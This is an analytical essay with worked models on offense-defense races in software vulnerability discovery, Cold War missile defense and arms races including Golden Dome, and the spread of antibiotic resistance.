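The flaw model assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. The defender will then have found the same share of the attacker's flaws as of all flaws, so a defender who has found 20% of all flaws will have found 20% of the attacker's. The rate at which separate people find the same flaw is therefore a rough guide to how close the defender is to saturation.

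In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. Andy Ozment's earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found a rate of just under 8%. These figures cover different software and periods, so they don't establish a trend. They are also easy to get wrong. Herr and colleagues had to lower their first figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because they had counted duplicate reports that Google's testing software generated automatically.

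RAND, an American research organization, studied zero days, which are flaws that are still secret. According to a press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint, the chance of two people finding the same flaw was about 5.7% a year, and a zero day stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. If the yearly chance stays constant, about a third of these flaws would have a second discoverer within 6.9 years.

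Taken at face value, rates between 6% and 22% put defenders well below the halfway point at which attackers' gains peak. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla drew the pessimistic conclusion from low rediscovery that repairing the flaws defenders find hardly reduces what attackers have, because attackers are unlikely to know about those flaws. The model supports this when attackers have found few flaws, but the argument weakens as they search harder. One more discovery by the defender removes A/N usable flaws on average, which in the ten-flaw program is 0.1 when attackers have found one flaw and 0.9 when they have found nine.

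Recorded rediscovery rates are poor measures of saturation. They miss many rediscoveries, because criminals and intelligence agencies don't report what they find and people usually stop looking for a flaw once it has a patch (a corrected version of the code). The rates also overstate saturation in one respect, because everyone finds the easy flaws.

Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws, which both sides are certain to find, and 90 hard ones, of which each side finds 2%. The defender then knows about 85% of the flaws the attacker has found, but only 12% of all the flaws, so a high overlap doesn't show that the search is near saturation. The attacker can use about 1.8 flaws that the defender hasn't found. If both sides improve until each finds half of the hard flaws, that number rises to 22.5.

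There is evidence that some flaws are harder to find than others. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard it was to find flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the basis of Chrome. It concluded that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others. This is encouraging for defenders at current levels of effort, but it doesn't show how many hard-to-find flaws are left.

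Discoveries also cluster in time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. In Herr and colleagues' data for Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Patching explains some of this, but people may also start looking in the same place at the same time, perhaps because of a new technique. An attacker may then be much more likely to know about a flaw that a defender has just found than the yearly average suggests.

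### A steady supply of new flaws

The flaw model has a fixed number of flaws, but companies keep adding new ones as they change their software. Suppose the ten-flaw program gains some new flaws at the start of each year after the first. Both sides spend 5 a year, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The table gives the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect from each year's search, excluding any saved from earlier years.

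| New flaws per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Saturation fails if new flaws arrive as fast as the defender can repair them. With six new flaws a year, the number left unrepaired keeps growing, and eventually the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise expect defense to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

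Some evidence suggests that careful developers can keep ahead of attackers. Ozment's doctoral research found that the rate at which people discovered flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was falling over time. But a falling count can also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 reports of flaws in Mozilla's software and smaller numbers in two other projects. For Mozilla, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Anyone using discovery rates to measure how many flaws are left has to adjust for effort, as the wartime analysts adjusted U-boat sightings for flying hours.

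### A race for each flaw

The yearly version still treats each year as a single round, after which the defender repairs everything at once. In reality, an attacker can use a flaw before the defender repairs it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that adding more rounds would usually leave the basic pattern intact, but they had not explored this in depth.

Suppose instead that the two sides race to find each flaw. One new flaw appears every month, and each side has a constant chance per month of finding any given flaw. If the attacker's chance is a and the defender's is d, the attacker finds the flaw first in a share a/(a + d) of cases. This is the ratio form with m = 1. Economists have found the same connection in patent races, as Jia and colleagues explain. Doubling both search speeds doesn't change how often each side wins, but it shortens the time the winner has the flaw to itself.

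Patching takes time too. If each side needs T months on average to find a flaw, and L more months pass before users are protected, the average number of usable flaws in the attacker's hands at any moment is

new flaws per month × (L + (T/2) × e^(−L/T))

| Average search time for each side | Flaws attackers find first, per year | Usable flaws, instant patching | Usable flaws, two-month patching |
|---|---|---|---|
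| 10 months | 6 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 5 months | 6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 month | 6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| almost none | 6 | almost 0 | 2.0 |

In this version, even a small increase in search speed helps the defender, provided that search speeds have stayed constant long enough for the number of flaws to settle. But when patching takes two months, the attacker always has at least two usable flaws on average, however hard the defender searches. This minimum is the number of new flaws per month multiplied by the patching time in months, so beyond some point a defender should spend money on writing better code or installing patches sooner rather than on more searching.

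Attackers regain their early advantage when both sides suddenly get better at searching old code. With ten undiscovered old flaws and instant patching, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises to a peak of 2.5 and then declines, as in the original model. If both sides search ten times as fast, the peak moves from about seven months to three weeks but doesn't get higher.

When patching takes two months, the number of usable flaws peaks at 3.1 if each side needs ten months to find a given flaw. If each needs only one month, the peak is 8.6, because attackers find most of the flaws before the first patches protect anyone. A jump in search speed can therefore be dangerous for a while even if it helps defenders in the long run.

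### AI on both sides

AI that finds flaws is the obvious source of such a jump. In 2019, people still regularly found flaws that automated tools missed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of better tools ambiguous. AI models have since become much better at finding flaws. The calculation above gives one reason to let defenders use a new model first, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

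Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might also help defenders by making the two sides' discoveries more similar. In the extreme case, both sides use the same tool and find flaws in the same order. An attacker whose effort A is no greater than the defender's effort D then has no usable flaws, and one whose effort is greater has A − D. In the ten-flaw program with an effort of 5 each, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws falls from 2.5 to zero.

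Adaptive attackers who know which tool the defender uses can look for the flaws it tends to miss. At the opposite extreme, they start from the other end of the list, and with an effort of 5 on each side, all five flaws they find are usable. Running the leading AI models on the same code and counting the flaws they have in common would be useful, but it would measure the overlap only at one point in time. A more informative test would tell the attacking team which model the defenders had used and let it choose its own method.

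AI also affects the number of new flaws by writing code. Studies of AI-written code often count flaws per line or per task, but the race depends on the total. If AI doubles the amount of code a company produces and each line has a quarter fewer flaws, the company still adds 50% more flaws. In the race with two-month patching, a tenfold increase in search speed cuts the attacker's usable flaws from 6.1 to 2.1, and tripling the number of new flaws would raise it back to 6.2.

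## Missile defense and the arms race it provokes

In the 1960s the United States considered defending its cities against Soviet nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued that the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel most of the benefit. In late 1966 he prepared *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which estimates American deaths both as a snapshot, with no Soviet response, and after the Soviet Union adapts.

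### What the Nike systems were meant to stop

The US Army began work on a missile defense called Nike-Zeus in 1955. Its interceptors were slow, so crews would have had to launch them while the target was still in space, where a light decoy moves just like a warhead. Its radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at once, so a large attack would have overwhelmed them. President Eisenhower rejected a plan to deploy the system for $13 billion to $14 billion. McNamara later wrote that newer equipment would have replaced most of it almost before it was ready.

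The newer equipment, Nike-X, had electronically steered radars and an interceptor, Sprint, that was fast enough to launch after air resistance had separated light decoys from warheads. A second interceptor, Spartan, would reach more than 400 nautical miles to protect the areas between defended cities. McNamara still doubted that the radars would reliably distinguish good decoys from warheads, and he did not know how many high-altitude nuclear explosions it would take to blind them.

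He thought a light version costing about $4 billion might be worth building to stop a small Chinese attack or a missile launched by accident, discourage threats to fire one or a few missiles, and protect American missile silos. He opposed a larger system to protect cities from a full Soviet attack.

### Deaths with and without a Soviet response

The memorandum compares two versions of the larger system. These are its estimates for 1976 if the Soviet Union struck first.

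| Defense | Investment | US deaths, no Soviet response | US deaths after Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 million | 100 million |
| Lighter, with extra protection for 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavier, with extra protection for 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

The lighter defense cuts deaths by 85% in the snapshot, but by only 10% after the Soviet Union adds 200 mobile missiles. For the heavier defense, the reduction falls from 90% to 25% after the Soviet Union adds 650.

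The prediction depends on what Soviet leaders wanted. McNamara believed they wanted to be able to retaliate after an American first strike. The lighter defense would cut American deaths in that retaliation from 80 million to 15 million, which might no longer be enough to deter the United States. McNamara told President Johnson it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react to the defense.

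The heavier defense saves 5 million more lives than the lighter one if the Soviets don't respond, and 15 million more if they do. An analyst who ignored the Soviet response would have underestimated the benefit of spending the extra $9.5 billion. All these figures assume that both countries' defenses work well, and exclude deaths from firestorms and disease.

### The generals' case

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to build the lighter defense. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records their argument with McNamara. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, said that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response. He argued that any response would divert Soviet money from other uses, and that replacing one large warhead with several small ones would reduce each missile's total explosive power. He also said Soviet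 planners would be less sure of hitting their targets. Wheeler estimated that Nike-X might save 30 million to 50 million lives.

McNamara's figures partly support the chiefs. His table shows 10 million to 25 million fewer deaths even after the Soviet response, although he wrote that the response would leave no meaningful reduction in damage. His better argument was that the United States would then have to enlarge its defense again. He expected each country to spend $30 billion to $40 billion over two decades and end up no safer.

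General John McConnell of the Air Force pointed out that Soviet defenses had already forced the United States to spend heavily. McNamara replied that the United States had overreacted. A defense that stops few missiles can still be worthwhile if the other side spends more on countermeasures than the defense costs, but the Soviet defense probably didn't meet that test. McNamara put the cost of a full Soviet system at $20 billion to $25 billion. The United States had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on decoys and other penetration aids, though it was also buying new missiles.

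McNamara described this "action-reaction phenomenon" publicly in a September 1967 speech, which the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He also announced a light defense against China and, as the press commentary *The Wrong Race* (1967) reported, warned of pressure to expand it into a heavy defense against the Soviet Union. Supporters also saw the defense as a bargaining chip, and a RAND expert told Time in *The Missing Card* that the United States needed one.

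### Multiple warheads and the 1972 treaty

Missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carry several warheads and can send each to a different target. They are a common example of a weapon that missile defense provoked, because stopping three warheads takes three times as many interceptors as stopping one. McNamara's memorandum describes MIRVs on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, as part of a hedge against a larger Soviet threat, including a full-scale defense. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, made a similar argument to Congress in 1969, according to the Stimson Center.

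Yet *The Origin of MIRV* quotes Foster telling Congress that the idea began in 1961 and 1962, when planners had more targets than Minuteman missiles and looked for a way to split each missile's payload. Melvin Laird, a later secretary of defense, testified that funding for MIRVs began before the United States knew about the Soviet defense around Moscow. McNamara also had reason to favor MIRVs, because they let him cover more targets while refusing the military's requests for more missiles. A classified history from 1976, which the National Security Archive summarizes in *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, lists both penetrating defenses and hitting more targets among the expected benefits. Missile defense strengthened the case for MIRVs, but the United States might well have built them without it.

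Other American countermeasures have a clearer link to Soviet defenses. Air Force work on decoys and similar devices sped up in 1961 as intelligence estimates of those defenses changed, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. On the Soviet side, *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) reports that missile defense played no part in the outcome of a major debate about missile forces. By the end of 1969, people understood that simple decoys could defeat missile defense. This counts against the idea that American defenses drove Soviet decisions, although a countermeasure as cheap as a decoy would not have needed much debate.

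The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a later agreement reduced this to one site. The treaty removed most of the threat from defenses, but it didn't reverse the growth in warheads. The United States kept its MIRVs, which suggests it hadn't wanted them only to overcome defenses, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1975.

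### More missiles and more interceptors

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple formula from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress to show how a missile attack scales. The attacker fires A missiles, and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the target. Then

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

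The table uses P = 0.5 and Q = 1. Its last two rows assume that the interceptors cannot tell decoys from warheads and have to attack each object separately.

| Attack | Interceptors | Interceptors per object | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 missiles | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 missiles | 200 | 2 | 25 |
| 100 missiles, each with a warhead and a decoy | 200 | 1 | 50 |
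| 100 missiles, each with two warheads | 200 | 1 | 100 |

When both sides grow tenfold, half the missiles still get through, but the number of hits rises from 5 to 50. Equal growth therefore favors the attacker. Unlike a software company, which can in principle find every flaw, the defender in this formula can never stop every missile. MIRVs were so effective because doubling the number of warheads without adding interceptors quadruples the number of hits, as the last row shows.

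Even an average of less than one hit matters with nuclear weapons. If the defender fires four interceptors at each of ten missiles, the expected number of hits is only 0.6, but the chance of at least one is 48%. The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If a decoy fools the first interceptor, it will probably fool the next three as well, so a given warhead is more likely to get through than the formula gives.

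### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side pays for a measure with what the other side pays to cancel it. McNamara's memorandum gives several ratios for the same American defense, depending on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten in order to deter an attack.

| Deaths needed for deterrence | Soviet cost of offsetting $1 of US defense |
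|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

The defense looks like a waste of money if Soviet leaders would settle for 22 million deaths, and a good investment if they insisted on 66 million. Cost estimates also changed over time. According to a declassified memorandum held by the National Security Archive, offsetting both an American defense and more accurate American missiles would cost the Soviet Union about as much as the defense would cost the United States. The memorandum also cites earlier estimates that put the American cost at 2 to 10 times the Soviet cost.

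In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, proposed a test for the space-based defenses that Reagan wanted. A defense had to work, be able to survive an attack, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it had to cost less than the attacker's reply. A defense that has provided protection cheaply so far can still fail this test if the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors.

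The salvo formula shows how demanding this is. To keep the expected number of hits constant, the defender needs roughly

extra interceptors per extra missile = D/A + 1 / ln(1/(1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With P = 0.5 and one interceptor per missile, each new missile calls for 2.4 more interceptors, so an interceptor passes Nitze's test only if it costs less than 41% as much as a missile. With four interceptors per missile, each new missile calls for 5.4, and the limit falls to 18%. The more thorough the defense already is, the cheaper the next interceptor has to be.

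### Richardson's equations

Nitze's test compares one addition with one reply, but each reply can lead to another. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described the whole sequence with a pair of equations. For countries X and Y, the first is

change in X's arms = reaction × Y's arms − restraint × X's arms + motive

and the second is the same with X and Y exchanged. Reaction measures how strongly a country responds to its rival's arms. Restraint reflects the burden of the arms it already has. Motive covers ambitions and grievances that don't depend on the rival's arms.

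Suppose reaction is 0.5, restraint 1 and motive 1 on each side. Both countries settle at 2 units of arms, because 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 2 + 1 = 0. If X's motive rises to 2 while Y's arms stay at 2, X moves to 3 and leads by 1 unit. But Y responds by moving toward 2.5, X responds to that, and X settles at 3.33 and Y at 2.67. X's lead is now 0.67, and their combined arms have risen from 4 units to 6. An analyst who held Y's arms fixed would overstate the lead by half and miss a quarter of the increase in X's own arms.

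The arms race settles down only if

X's restraint × Y's restraint > X's reaction × Y's reaction

Here the products are 1 and 0.25. If both reactions rose to 1.2, the second product would be 1.44 and arms would grow without limit. Even a stable race can be wasteful, because with both reactions at 0.9, the same rise in X's motive adds 10 units to the combined total and gives X a lead of only 0.53.

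Richardson tested the equations on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. He plotted each year's increase in the combined budget against its size, and the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73. If both alliances had the same reaction and restraint, the slope equals reaction minus restraint, so a positive value implies an unstable race. But there were only four yearly increases, and countries that ignored each other and raised their budgets by a fixed percentage every year would also have produced a straight line.

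Later results have been mixed. In studies of American and Soviet spending after 1945, a country's own previous budget often predicted its next one better than its rival's budget did. The economists Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found some evidence of the action-reaction pattern between India and Pakistan but little between Greece and Turkey. The equations are therefore a poor general method for forecasting budgets.

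Rivals may still react to each other's weapons. The United States spent $1.2 billion on penetration aids, or around $0.2 billion a year, when its defense budget was about $70 billion. A reaction that small wouldn't be visible in total spending, even though it could undo a defense costing many times as much. Counts of warheads, decoys and interceptors would be a better test of whether one weapon provoked another.

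### States that choose how much to arm

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that think ahead. Each decides whether to attack and, in the fuller versions of the model, how much to spend on arms.

In the simplest version, arms levels are fixed and equal. Peace lets the states share the benefits they are disputing, but they must keep paying for arms. War eliminates the loser, and the winner gets everything and can stop arming. Rearranging the payoffs shows that neither state gains by attacking as long as an attacker's chance of victory is no higher than

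(d × (1 − a) + v/2) / (v − c + d × (1 + g))

Here a is the share of a state's yearly resources that goes to arms, v is the value of the disputed benefits, c is the yearly cost of having fought a war, g is the yearly gain from ruling the rival's territory, and d is the weight a state gives next year compared with this one.

Suppose d = 0.9, v = 0.4, c = 0.3 and g = 0.5. If each state spends 20% of its resources on arms, peace holds as long as an attacker's chance of victory is below 63%. If each spends 40%, the threshold falls to 51%, because the extra spending makes peace less attractive. Arms can deter an attack by lowering its chance of success, but their cost also gives both states a reason to end the rivalry by force.

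When states choose how much to arm, they must spend more to keep the peace if attacking is easier. Bressler and colleagues find that states are best off when defense has a large advantage and worst off at intermediate levels, where peace requires heavy spending and wars are long. A large offensive advantage can be somewhat better than an intermediate level, because wars then tend to be shorter and require fewer arms. Bressler and colleagues urge caution about this result, since governments have often started wars expecting a quick victory and fought for years. The result is also hard to apply to nuclear war, which could be both short and catastrophic.

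The model helps explain why the Soviet Union might have seen a defense of American cities as threatening. Interceptors that limit the damage from retaliation reduce a country's losses in a war, which makes a first strike more attractive. In the example with 20% spent on arms, reducing c from 0.3 to 0.1 for one state lowers its threshold for attacking from 63% to 56%.

### Golden Dome

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. They would attack missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, before they can release their warheads and decoys.

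The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined a much smaller problem, an attack by North Korea with one intercontinental missile or ten in quick succession. It concluded that the capabilities of current American defenses are low and will probably stay low for the next 15 years. The study left out Russia and China, whose forces are larger and more sophisticated, but noted that they could also bypass a missile defense with weapons such as nuclear-armed cruise missiles or underwater drones. This would be the same kind of substitution that followed the installation of metal detectors at airports.

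The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system broadly fitting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the system would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to engage just ten missiles at once. Interceptors in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from a given launch site to reach it in time. They also fall out of orbit after about five years, so CBO expects the country to need roughly 30,000 over the 20 years, at $22 million each.

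These figures allow a rough version of Nitze's test. If the number of satellites grows in proportion to the number of missiles, the defender needs about 3,000 more satellites over 20 years, costing $66 billion, to be able to engage an eleventh missile. If the attacker can add a missile for $100 million, the satellites would have to be 660 times cheaper for the defender to break even. Cheaper launches can't close that gap. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (C4ISRNET, 2025) reported that lower launch prices could cut older estimates for space-based defenses by up to 40%, but launches now make up less than 5% of the cost of CBO's space layer.

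The administration puts the cost of its Golden Dome plan at about $185 billion. The general in charge told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO acknowledges that the Pentagon hasn't published its design, which may be smaller than the one CBO priced or draw on other budgets. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute gives a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The total depends heavily on how many space interceptors the country buys. A smaller total wouldn't by itself mean that adding an interceptor costs less than adding a missile.

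Independent critics doubt that the space layer would work well even at the higher price. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) call it brittle and argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Lamb and Grego, who led the American Physical Society study, argue against the project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the system it examined with the forces they already have, but might still build more missiles to be sure of keeping that ability.

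A narrower aim would be easier to meet. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a system meant to stop attacks by rogue states and strikes aimed at killing the country's leaders. McNamara thought a light defense could work against a small Chinese force, cutting American deaths from 10 million to 1 million if China had 75 missiles. But CBO warns that regional adversaries might respond with more missiles or better countermeasures. If an attacker launched 20 missiles together, the space layer of the system CBO analyzed could engage at most ten, leaving the rest to interceptors on the ground.

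## Antibiotic resistance

Many antibiotics have become far less useful within years or decades of their introduction because bacteria have adapted to them. Unlike Soviet planners, who could study an American missile defense and decide how to answer it, bacteria adapt through selection, in which the ones that happen to survive a drug multiply and gradually replace the ones it kills. The process follows a simple rule, so it is possible to calculate how long a drug can look almost perfect while resistance to it spreads.

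### From one in a million to half

Suppose one in a million of the bacteria in an infection has a mutation that protects it from the drug. The drug kills nearly all the others, the immune system usually clears the rest, and the patient recovers, so the doctor has good reason to prescribe the drug again. But the surviving bacteria no longer compete with the ones the drug killed, and if some of them reach another patient, the next infection starts with a larger share of resistant bacteria.

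Antibiotics also act on harmless bacteria elsewhere in the body. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) describes a study of 60 volunteers who took a short course of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Researchers detected 61 cases in which gut bacteria with a mutation in a particular gene took over, and most of these takeovers showed no sign of reversing.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the number of resistant cells divided by the number of susceptible ones. If a resistant cell leaves w descendants for each one that a susceptible cell leaves, then

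odds after t generations = starting odds × w^t

Biologists call w the relative fitness. The table starts with one resistant cell in a million and uses w = 2, so the odds double each generation.

| Generation | Odds | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.033 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 25 | 34 | 97% |

At generation 10, about one cell in a thousand is resistant, so a snapshot estimate would be that the drug stops about 99.9% of the bacteria. A laboratory that tested 350 cells would have a 70% chance of finding no resistance. By generation 20, the drug fails against half the population.

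A second measurement one generation later would let the laboratory calculate w. The resistant share is then 0.2%, a tiny change in percentage points, but the odds have doubled. With w known, the laboratory could predict that resistant cells will make up half the population in about nine more generations, provided w stays the same. The laboratory would need many thousands of samples to measure such small shares accurately.

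Making resistance rarer at the start delays the takeover only a little. If one cell in a billion were resistant instead of one in a million, resistant cells would need 30 generations instead of 20 to reach half the population. Reducing their advantage delays it longer. With w = 1.1 and a start of one in a million, they would need 145 generations.

### A plate with rising doses

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) made this process visible in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*. They built a 120 by 60 cm dish and filled it with bands of gel with increasing doses of antibiotic toward the middle. A layer of softer gel on top let bacteria swim. The researchers released *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in the drug-free bands at the ends. The bacteria used up the food around them and spread until they reached a dose that stopped them. Only a mutant that could grow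 at that dose got any farther, and its descendants fanned out until they reached the next band.

| Drug | Doses, as multiples of the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* | Time to reach and cover the highest dose | Increase in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim | 0, 3, 30, 300, 3,000 | 10 days | 10,000-fold |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0, 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 | 12 days | 100,000-fold |

The bacteria therefore took two and a half to three days per step on average, including the time they spent swimming across each band.

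In another version of the experiment, Baym and colleagues put the highest dose (3,000 times the normal dose for trimethoprim, 2,000 times for ciprofloxacin) right next to the drug-free gel, and the bacteria never adapted to it. They did adapt when one band of moderate dose lay in between, though more slowly if that dose was too high. A cell usually needs several mutations to survive 3,000 times the normal dose, and the moderate band let cells with the first mutation multiply until some acquired the next. So testing the highest dose against ordinary bacteria doesn't show how long that dose will keep working, because this depends on whether the bacteria can first adapt to weaker doses nearby.

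Some of the most resistant mutants arose behind the front, where their relatives had already used up the nutrients and blocked their path. When the researchers moved three of these mutants ahead of the front, all three grew at an antibiotic dose that bacteria at the front could not survive. An analyst who sampled only the front would have underestimated the resistance already on the plate.

Some lineages mutated faster because they had a fault in the gene for checking copied DNA. They collected more than 60 mutations each, compared with fewer than 12 in the other lineages, but reached the highest dose of trimethoprim at about the same time as the others.

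Later experiments have repeated the basic result with other drugs. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, *E. coli* reached the highest dose of ampicillin within nine days, and resistance rose more than 400-fold. But these plates leave out much of what happens in hospitals. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which used a smaller plate, lists among its limitations that it used a single laboratory strain and did not capture the transfer of resistance genes between bacteria.

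### Resistance older than the drug

Histories of antibiotics often list when each drug arrived and when someone first reported resistance to it. These are some commonly cited dates.

| Drug | Introduced | Resistance first reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfonamides | 1930s | 1950, in *E. coli*, from people |
| Penicillin | 1941 | 1942, in staphylococci |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988, in enterococci |
| Methicillin | 1960 | 1961, in staphylococci |

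The gaps, such as one year for penicillin and thirty for vancomycin, are an unreliable measure of how long bacteria took to adapt. The sulfonamide date shows one reason. It comes from *Antimicrobial Drug Resistance in Escherichia coli from Humans and Food Animals*, which tested 1,729 stored samples, none older than 1950, so resistant *E. coli* may well have existed earlier.

Penicillin is a clearer case. Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, who were helping to develop the drug at Oxford, reported in 1940 that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys it, a year before doctors began treating patients with it. Penicillin comes from a mold and vancomycin from a soil bacterium, and other microbes had lived alongside such chemicals long before people used them as drugs. In 2011 researchers reported genes for resistance to penicillins, tetracyclines and vancomycin in 30,000-year-old permafrost from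 the Yukon.

If resistance already exists somewhere, the gap in the table measures how long resistance took to reach a germ that infects people and become common enough for a laboratory to notice. That time depends on how much doctors use the drug and how many samples laboratories test, as well as on the bacteria, so vancomycin's thirty-year gap is a poor guide to how long the next drug will last.

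Antibiotic use still affects resistance when the resistance genes are old. *A historical legacy of antibiotic utilization on bacterial seed banks in sediments* measured a sulfonamide resistance gene in dated layers of sediment and found that its amount in the 1970s matched the early history of prescriptions.

### What resistance costs the bacteria

Resistance often slows growth. Many of the ciprofloxacin-resistant mutants on the large plate grew less densely than their ancestors. Without the drug, such cells are at a disadvantage, so w falls below 1 and they become rare again under the same rule.

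Resistance usually declines more slowly without the drug than it spreads with it, because its harm to cells without the drug tends to be smaller than its benefit with the drug. The table assumes that the odds of a cell being resistant double in each generation with the drug and fall by a small percentage in each generation without it. The last column gives the share of generations that must include the drug for resistance to keep spreading.

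| Loss per generation without the drug | Generations to fall from half to one in a million | Resistance spreads if the drug is present in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 131 | 13% of generations |
| 1% | 1,375 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 0.14% |
| none | never | 0% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because at any moment some patients are taking the drug and others are not. But it explains why a large cut in use can fail. If resistance costs 1% per generation, reducing the drug's presence from 50% of generations to 5% slows the spread without reversing it. (Planting rules designed to delay resistance in insects also rely on keeping part of the population away from the toxin.)

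Resistant bacteria can also regain lost growth through a compensating mutation that leaves their resistance intact, which moves them down the table. Baym and colleagues counted more than 50 such mutants in a single trimethoprim run and more than 500 in a ciprofloxacin run. Once these mutants have emerged, withdrawing the drug may no longer reduce resistance.

### Finland and Britain

Finnish use of erythromycin tripled in the 1980s. *Erythromycin Resistance in Group A Strep* reports that resistance in group A streptococci, which cause many throat infections, then rose from 5% in 1988 to 13% in 1990. In 1991, national guidelines advised doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides, the group of antibiotics that includes erythromycin. *The Effect of Changes in the Consumption of Macrolide Antibiotics* (Seppala, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) tracked the results in more than 39,000 samples.

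Britain cut its use of sulfonamides much more deeply. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, Livermore and colleagues, 2001) compared samples from the Royal London Hospital in 1991 and 1999. *Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials now little used* (Bean, Livermore and colleagues, 2005) examined samples from the same hospital in 2004.

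| | Finland, macrolides | Britain, sulfonamides |
|---|---|---|
| Use before | 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 people (1991) | 320,000 prescriptions a year (1991) |
| Use after | 1.38 (1992) | 7,000 (1999) |
| Fall in use | 43% | 98% |
| Resistance before | 16.5% (1992) | 39.7% (1991) |
| Resistance after | 8.6% (1996) | 46.0% (1999), 45.5% (2004) |

Resistance nearly halved in Finland after a moderate cut in use of the relevant antibiotics. In Britain, it rose between 1991 and 1999 despite an almost complete cut. That rise could be due to chance, but resistance is very unlikely to have fallen by much.

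According to Pennings, resistance peaked at 19% in 1993, after antibiotic use had already dropped, so a measurement taken that year would have made the Finnish policy look unsuccessful. The odds of resistance rose by about 69% a year between 1988 and 1990 and fell by about 26% a year between 1993 and 1996. At those rates, reversing two years of growth takes nearly three and a half years.

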